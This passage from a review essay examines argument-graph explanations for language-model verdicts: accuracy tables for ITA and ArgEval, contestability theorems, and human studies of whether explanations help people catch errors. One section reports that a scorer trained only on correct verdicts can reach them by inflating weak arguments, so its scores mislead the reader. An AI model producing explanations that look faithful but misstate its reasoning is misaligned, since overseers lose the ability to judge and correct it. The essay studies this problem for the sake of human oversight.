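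The researchers tested ITA on 750 claims split evenly among true, false and uncertain, and on 1,746 claims from AVeriTeC. They compared it with versions of Qwen3-8B that gave a verdict directly. They also tested whether the scorers could rank arguments by quality, using sets of four arguments that GPT-5 had written in descending order of strength. A ranking figure of 1 means perfect agreement with that order.

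| System | Mixed claims | AVeriTeC (balanced accuracy) | Ranking of arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict, untrained | 0.635 | 0.454 | – |
| Direct verdict, fine-tuned on correct labels | 0.659 | 0.446 | – |
| Direct verdict, reinforcement learning | 0.592 | 0.485 | – |
| Arguments, untrained scores | 0.585 | 0.406 | 0.878 |
| Arguments, scorer A trained on verdicts | 0.677 | 0.460 | 0.709 |
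| Scorer A, also trained on ranking and consistency | 0.584 | 0.466 | 0.921 |
| Scorer B, also trained on ranking and consistency | 0.590 | 0.471 | 0.944 |

Scorer A learned from arguments by GPT-5 and scorer B from arguments by Qwen3-8B. The best argumentative result is slightly higher than the best direct one on the mixed claims (0.677 to 0.659) and slightly lower on AVeriTeC (0.471 to 0.485). The confidence intervals overlap on both datasets, so neither difference means much. The improvement over untrained scores is clear, and scorer A trained on verdicts alone beats both the untrained and the fine-tuned direct models on both datasets. Starting the claim at 0.5 therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy. The result was weaker with a second small model, Gemma-4-E4B. Its direct verdicts scored higher than every argumentative version, narrowly on the mixed claims (0.524 to 0.517) and by more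 on AVeriTeC (0.444 to 0.404).

The ranking column is more worrying. The most accurate scorer on the mixed claims ranks arguments worse than the untrained model does (0.709 compared with 0.878). Its training rewarded correct verdicts, which it can reach without judging arguments well. If it correctly identifies a claim as true, it can give a weak argument for the claim 0.8 and a good argument against it 0.2, and DF-QuAD will return the right verdict. The explanation is still faithful to the procedure, but a reader will take 0.8 to mean a strong argument, when it partly means that the scorer rated the claim as likely to be true. If the reader then corrects the scores to match the merits of the arguments, the verdict may get worse.

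The paper's figures don't prove that this is what happened. The researchers say that an argument has no single correct strength, and that the synthetic training data may have added noise. The conflict between accuracy and ranking isn't inevitable. Training scorer A on ranking as well cut its accuracy on the mixed claims from 0.677 to 0.584, but when the researchers replaced DF-QuAD with the quadratic energy semantics, the same training left accuracy almost unchanged (0.681 and 0.680). They give no ranking figures for those versions, so they haven't shown that one scorer can have both the best accuracy and meaningful scores.

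The authors describe ITA's guarantee as "procedural faithfulness" and say that the arguments may be incomplete or incorrect. They also warn that fluent arguments can make a wrong verdict more credible, and recommend checking the output against trusted evidence.

### What a correction can achieve

Contestability is supposed to let people correct wrong arguments or scores. Freedman and colleagues prove, for example, that weakening an objection to a claim can never lower the claim's final strength. A person arguing with a chatbot has no such guarantee, since the model may ignore an objection or accept a bad one.

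But the theorem concerns only the direction of the change and holds even when the user is mistaken, so it does not guarantee that a correction improves the decision. In the paper's example, lowering the score of a faulty attacker corrected the verdict. If the attacker had been sound and the claim false, the same adjustment would have replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one, and the theorem would still have held.

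Corrections matter more in ArgEval, the treatment-recommendation system by Dejl and colleagues, because they also apply to later patients. The researchers tested it on nine treatments for 360 invented patients, with correct answers from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. For one patient, the system ranked a high dose of radiotherapy and surgery above a more suitable drug. The researchers adjusted the base scores in the radiotherapy graph and reworded two descriptions so that the language model would recognise when a tumour's location ruled out surgery. These changes, prompted by that single patient, raised the share of recommendations that matched the correct answers from 0.801 to 0.878 across the whole dataset.

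That is a large gain from a small amount of work, and it is the best demonstration of contestability in this literature. But it is a single demonstration by researchers who knew the right answer, and a mistaken correction would have spread just as widely. The theorem did not cover half of the repair, which changed how the language model read the patient descriptions rather than the arguments or their scores. The corrected system only just beat the same language model, gpt-oss-20b, scoring each treatment directly without a graph (0.8784 to 0.8775). It ranked the treatments by suitability somewhat better, scoring 0.978 against 0.958 on a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking. ArgEval's larger advantage was that even its most computationally demanding version generated less than half as much text.

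In ArgEval, letting the language model set a starting score for each treatment lowered the match rate in all eight comparisons, in one case from 0.69 to 0.44. Dejl and colleagues suggest that a treatment with a high score in general may still be wrong for a particular patient. In an ArgLLM, the model scores the very claim it has to judge, so the score can already reflect its answer, whereas in ArgEval it sets the score before seeing any patient. Part of the drop may come from the measure, which accepts overlapping ranges of scores. A treatment that stays at exactly 0.5 because no argument applies to the patient can count as a match whatever the correct answer is.

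### Stronger models

None of these experiments used a frontier model from 2026. GPT-4o was the most capable model in the ArgLLM study, and ArgEval and ITA used small open models. A stronger model might write better arguments and score them more sensibly, but it would also be better at answering directly, so the accuracy gap between the two methods could stay the same. The only hint comes from MedClaim, where using a neutral claim score and one layer of arguments made GPT-4o mini 12 points less accurate than asking it directly, and the larger GPT-4o 11 points less accurate. ArgLLM-App, the web version by Dejl and colleagues, already runs on OpenAI's models, so repeating the comparison with a newer one should not be difficult.

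## Testing whether the explanations help people

Better arguments and more sensible scores are of little use to people who can't tell when the system is wrong. Only experiments with people can show whether an explanation helps them notice the system's errors.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 experiments that tested explanations of all kinds on people. Explanations that did well on one measure often did not do well on another. They tended to make people feel they understood a model better, but tests of people's actual understanding gave mixed results. About half of the studies that measured trust found that explanations increased it. People may also like an explanation without trusting the system more, and neither liking nor trust shows that they can find the system's errors or make better decisions with it.

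Trust is especially easy to misread. Suppose a system gives 100 yes-or-no verdicts and 20 are wrong. Without explanations, a user overrules 12 of the wrong verdicts and 4 of the right ones, and so makes 88 correct decisions. With persuasive explanations, the user trusts the system more and overrules only 4 of the wrong verdicts and 1 of the right ones. The user accepts 95 verdicts instead of 84, which would look like a success in a study of trust, but makes only 83 correct decisions.

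A bad explanation can do harm even when the verdict is right. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 160 people. When correct AI advice came with an incorrect explanation, people and AI together performed worse, and people inferred faulty ways of doing the task that still hindered them after they stopped working with the AI. An ArgLLM can produce the same combination when it reaches the right verdict from badly scored arguments.

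### Liking and trust

Rago's own group has tested argumentative explanations on users of a film recommender. *Argumentative explanations for interactive recommendations* (Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that derives its explanations from an argument graph and lets users question a recommendation and give feedback. The system presents explanations as text, a table or a conversation. According to Rago's 2024 overview, people understood the recommender better and trusted it more after an explanation in any of the three formats. They generally wanted more information but disagreed about which format was best.

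The rise in trust is hard to attribute to argumentation, because all three formats were argumentative and the comparison was with users' trust before they had seen any explanation. A plain list of reasons might have raised trust as much. Film recommendations are also an easier test than cancer predictions, because users know their own taste and can spot a bad recommendation without an explanation, whereas a patient can't judge a prediction unaided.

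*Argumentation based explanations*, a study of recommender systems from outside Rago's group, compared argumentative explanations with other kinds. Participants thought the argumentative ones were better and more informative, and were more satisfied with the system overall. But this seemed to hold only for people who tend to decide by intuition. If this is also true elsewhere, the people who like these explanations most may not be the ones who examine them most carefully.

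### Felt and actual understanding

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) measured how well people understood explanations and how well they thought they understood them. The explanations were for QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. The analysis covered 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, all of whom read about invented patients.

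None of the explanations tested in this study were argumentative. The study compared two feature attribution methods, SHAP and the simpler Occlusion-1. SHAP averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, while Occlusion-1 resets one feature to a healthy baseline and measures how much the predicted risk changes. All participants saw SHAP as a chart. Half also saw Occlusion-1 as a chart, and the other half saw it as text.

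On a scale from 0 to 10, the public rated their understanding at 5.62 for the SHAP chart, 5.49 for the Occlusion-1 chart and 6.55 for the text. The medical students gave 6.18, 6.81 and 6.73. In both groups, only the text scored significantly higher than SHAP. Both groups trusted Occlusion-1 about 0.4 points more than SHAP overall. When the researchers separated the formats, this difference was clear only for the text among the public and only for the chart among the students.

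Participants then had to pick the correct description of the percentages from four options, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The odds in the paper correspond to success rates among the public of about 32% for SHAP and 24% for Occlusion-1. Among the medical students, the rates were about 24% for SHAP and 39% for Occlusion-1. The paper described only the 39% rate as reliably better than guessing.

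One of the study's examples is easy to misread. QCancer gives a 65-year-old heavy smoker who has difficulty swallowing a 31.9% risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer. Occlusion-1 attributes 30.8 percentage points to the difficulty swallowing and 28.7 to her age, and the six features shown add up to about 108. Each number is the change in her risk if only that feature were normal, but many readers will take it for a share of the total risk, which was one of the wrong options in the study.

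Rago and colleagues concede that the test may have been too hard, but they also think the result casts doubt on how well people understand feature attribution in general. That doubt counts against feature attribution, the main rival of argument graphs, but it doesn't show that people understand the graphs any better. Vasileiou and colleagues cite the study's finding about format as a sign that argumentation suits medicine, since one argument graph can be presented in several formats. However, the text that participants found easiest was a feature attribution put into words, so feature attribution has some of this flexibility too.

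Rago and colleagues describe a study by other researchers of how British GPs use QCancer. After seeing its prediction, the GPs reversed their decision about referring a patient only 3% of the time, but the changed decisions were more consistent with clinical guidelines. In a follow-up, adding a chart of feature weights did not improve the GPs' trust in the algorithm or their use of it. Researchers could test argumentative explanations in the same way.

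### Whether people weigh arguments as the rules do

An argument graph makes sense to readers only if they weigh arguments in roughly the way the gradual semantics does. In *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022) tested this on 98 master's students in Belgrade with no background in argumentation theory. In each of 16 tasks, the students read two to four short arguments and rated each one from "very weak" to "very strong". Fifty-seven students also saw a graph of the attacks between the arguments, while the other 41 saw only the text. The table shows how often their ratings agreed with each principle.

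| Principle | What it requires | Text only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Adding unconnected arguments leaves a ranking unchanged | 73% | 89% |
| Anonymity within a task | Arguments in equivalent positions get equal ratings | 72% | 91% |
| Anonymity between tasks | Graphs of the same shape get the same ratings | 25% | 64% |
| Void precedence | An unattacked argument beats an attacked one | 47% | 73% |
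| Maximality | An unattacked argument gets the top rating | 39% | 57% |

Rago cites this experiment as an example of the validation that argumentative explanations need. It only partly supports the idea that these explanations match how people already reason, since students without a graph followed three of the five principles less than half the time. The graph clearly brought students' ratings closer to the theory. It may have helped them follow the arguments, or let them rate each one by looking at the arrows.

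Closer agreement isn't always desirable, either. Anonymity requires people to rate arguments by their position in the graph and ignore their content. Vesic and colleagues suggest that people depart from anonymity partly because they draw on their own knowledge, which is much of what a human overseer contributes.

The experiment also used graphs unlike those DF-QuAD is meant for. They had no supports or base scores, and several contained two arguments that attacked each other. DF-QuAD calculates scores layer by layer, so it has nowhere to start in such a loop. The low figures for maximality do not count against DF-QuAD, because under it an argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base score. Vesic and colleagues suggest that graphs with starting weights might model human reasoning better.

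The second study in *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (Teovanović, Vesic and Yun, 2026) only partly replicated the first. Graphs helped again, but not with the principles that were new to this study. One of these was simple reinstatement, roughly the idea that an argument recovers when another argument defeats its attacker. Readers of a two-layer ArgLLM graph need to follow that step. A short tutorial improved performance on several principles, so some training might help overseers too. People who weren't given a graph also did better if they drew one.

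The case for graphs is less clear when people analyse a debate themselves. In *Text vs graphs in argument analysis* (2021), twenty people worked on political debates in text and graph editors, and each medium had advantages.

### What people change when they meet a contradiction

A system that people can contest also depends on what they choose to change. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave people everyday beliefs and then contradicted those beliefs. For example, someone might believe that worried people find it hard to concentrate and that a particular person is worried, then learn that this person is concentrating well. They can restore consistency by giving up either the general rule or the belief that this person is worried.

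In the first experiment, 62 people explained such contradictions in their own words, and 83% of the classifiable explanations changed the rule, for instance by allowing that some people cope well with worry. In the second, 60 people received an explanation from a source that the researchers called trustworthy, and 86% of their revisions changed a rule or more than two statements. The third experiment, also with 60 people, used specific cases instead of general rules, and 67% of revisions went further than consistency required. In the simplest problems, where one change would have been enough, people made an average of 2.14 changes.

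The paper concludes that AI systems that model a user's beliefs should account for broad revisions of this kind, to align better with human thinking. "Align" here means matching how people reason, rather than making an AI system pursue the right goals, although a workshop version on Rago's publication list has "AI Alignment" in its title. The experiments involved no AI system and no argument graph. They also show little about what explanations add, because everyone in the second and third experiments received one. Those explanations described exceptions to a rule, which makes changing the rule an obvious response.

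If people treat argument graphs in the same way, they may respond to one bad verdict by rewriting a general argument. In ArgEval, that change would also apply to later patients. The researchers didn't score revisions as right or wrong, so we can't tell from their results whether this habit would make such a system better or worse.

### Adoption, and the field's view of itself

Researchers in the field openly acknowledge that they have little evidence on whether their explanations help people. *Can We Move Argumentative XAI into the Research & Innovation Mainstream?* (Kampik, Rago and colleagues, 2025) reports a discussion from a workshop on argumentative explainable AI. It is an editorial without formal peer review, but its criticisms carry some weight because they come from people who want the approach to succeed.

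Critics find no major real-world success for argumentative explanation, whether in a commercial product, a public service or the tools of another science. One reason is that hardly any deployed software reasons by argumentation, so there are few systems to which an explanation feature could be added. There are also few user studies, and researchers often concentrate on mathematical properties, such as finding the smallest set of arguments that guarantees a result, without checking whether users need them. The software for argumentative explanation consists largely of one-off prototypes and research scripts, which outsiders struggle to reuse. The work appears mainly in venues where the reviewers are argumentation specialists who are "already 'sold'" on its relevance.

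Kampik and colleagues want more research with psychologists, social scientists and specialists in human-computer interaction, and closer work with experts in particular applications. One of their examples is a decision-support system that explains its inferences to experts from the Dutch National Police, who can check them. They also ask for datasets that reflect real unsolved problems and for well-documented software in popular languages such as Python and JavaScript. They urge other researchers to publish in applied venues and at machine-learning conferences, where reviewers will expect a convincing case.

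According to Rago's publication list, the ArgLLM paper appeared at AAAI, a general AI conference, and the study of argument scores appeared in the Findings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference. Non-specialists can also try ArgLLM-App. But both papers judge the systems mainly by their accuracy on benchmarks. Freedman and colleagues planned to evaluate ArgLLMs with human participants, and a 2026 follow-up paper still lists this as future work. As of February 2026, no title on Rago's list indicates a user study of ArgLLMs.

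### The missing trial

Vasileiou and colleagues propose four questions for evaluating systems of this kind:

- Does the system save time, or does inspecting and correcting its arguments take longer than working alone?
- Do people and the system together make fewer errors, and justify their decisions better, than either would alone?
- How easily can people find and correct mistakes, and do the corrections carry through the reasoning properly?
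- Does the system reduce mental effort or add to it?

They call adapting existing evaluation methods to contestable systems "a big open challenge". The natural first test is whether people can find mistakes, because the theorem about corrections doesn't help someone who hasn't noticed what needs correcting.

A fairly simple trial could test this. Researchers would collect claims that an ArgLLM has judged, some rightly and some wrongly, and randomly assign overseers to two groups. One group would see only the verdict, and the other would also see the argument graph with its scores. Each overseer would accept or reject the verdicts without looking up the answers. The researchers would mainly measure how many wrong verdicts the overseers rejected, but they would also have to count the correct verdicts rejected, since a person who rejects everything catches every error. They could answer two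 of the other questions with little extra work by timing the overseers and asking about their mental effort.

Suppose 60% of overseers catch an error when they see a plain answer. A trial would need about 152 people per group, each judging one wrong verdict, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75% at the 5% significance level. Splitting the 94 members of the public in the QCancer study into two groups would give 47 per group, enough to detect a rise only if it reached about 85%. If each person judged ten wrong verdicts, about 43 people per group might be enough to detect the rise to 75%, assuming the correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers that Rago and colleagues used in their power calculation. The QCancer study's online participants received $4.50 on average, so paying 304 people for a session of similar length would cost less than $1,400.

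A third group should read the same arguments as ordinary text, without links or scores. If this group caught as many errors as the group with the graph, the benefit would come from reading reasons on both sides, and the links and scores would not be helping the overseer.

The trial should also include different kinds of error. An overseer may spot a plainly false supporting argument but not notice that a verdict depends mostly on the claim's starting score. With separate results for each kind of error, designers could tell whether to work on the arguments or the starting score.
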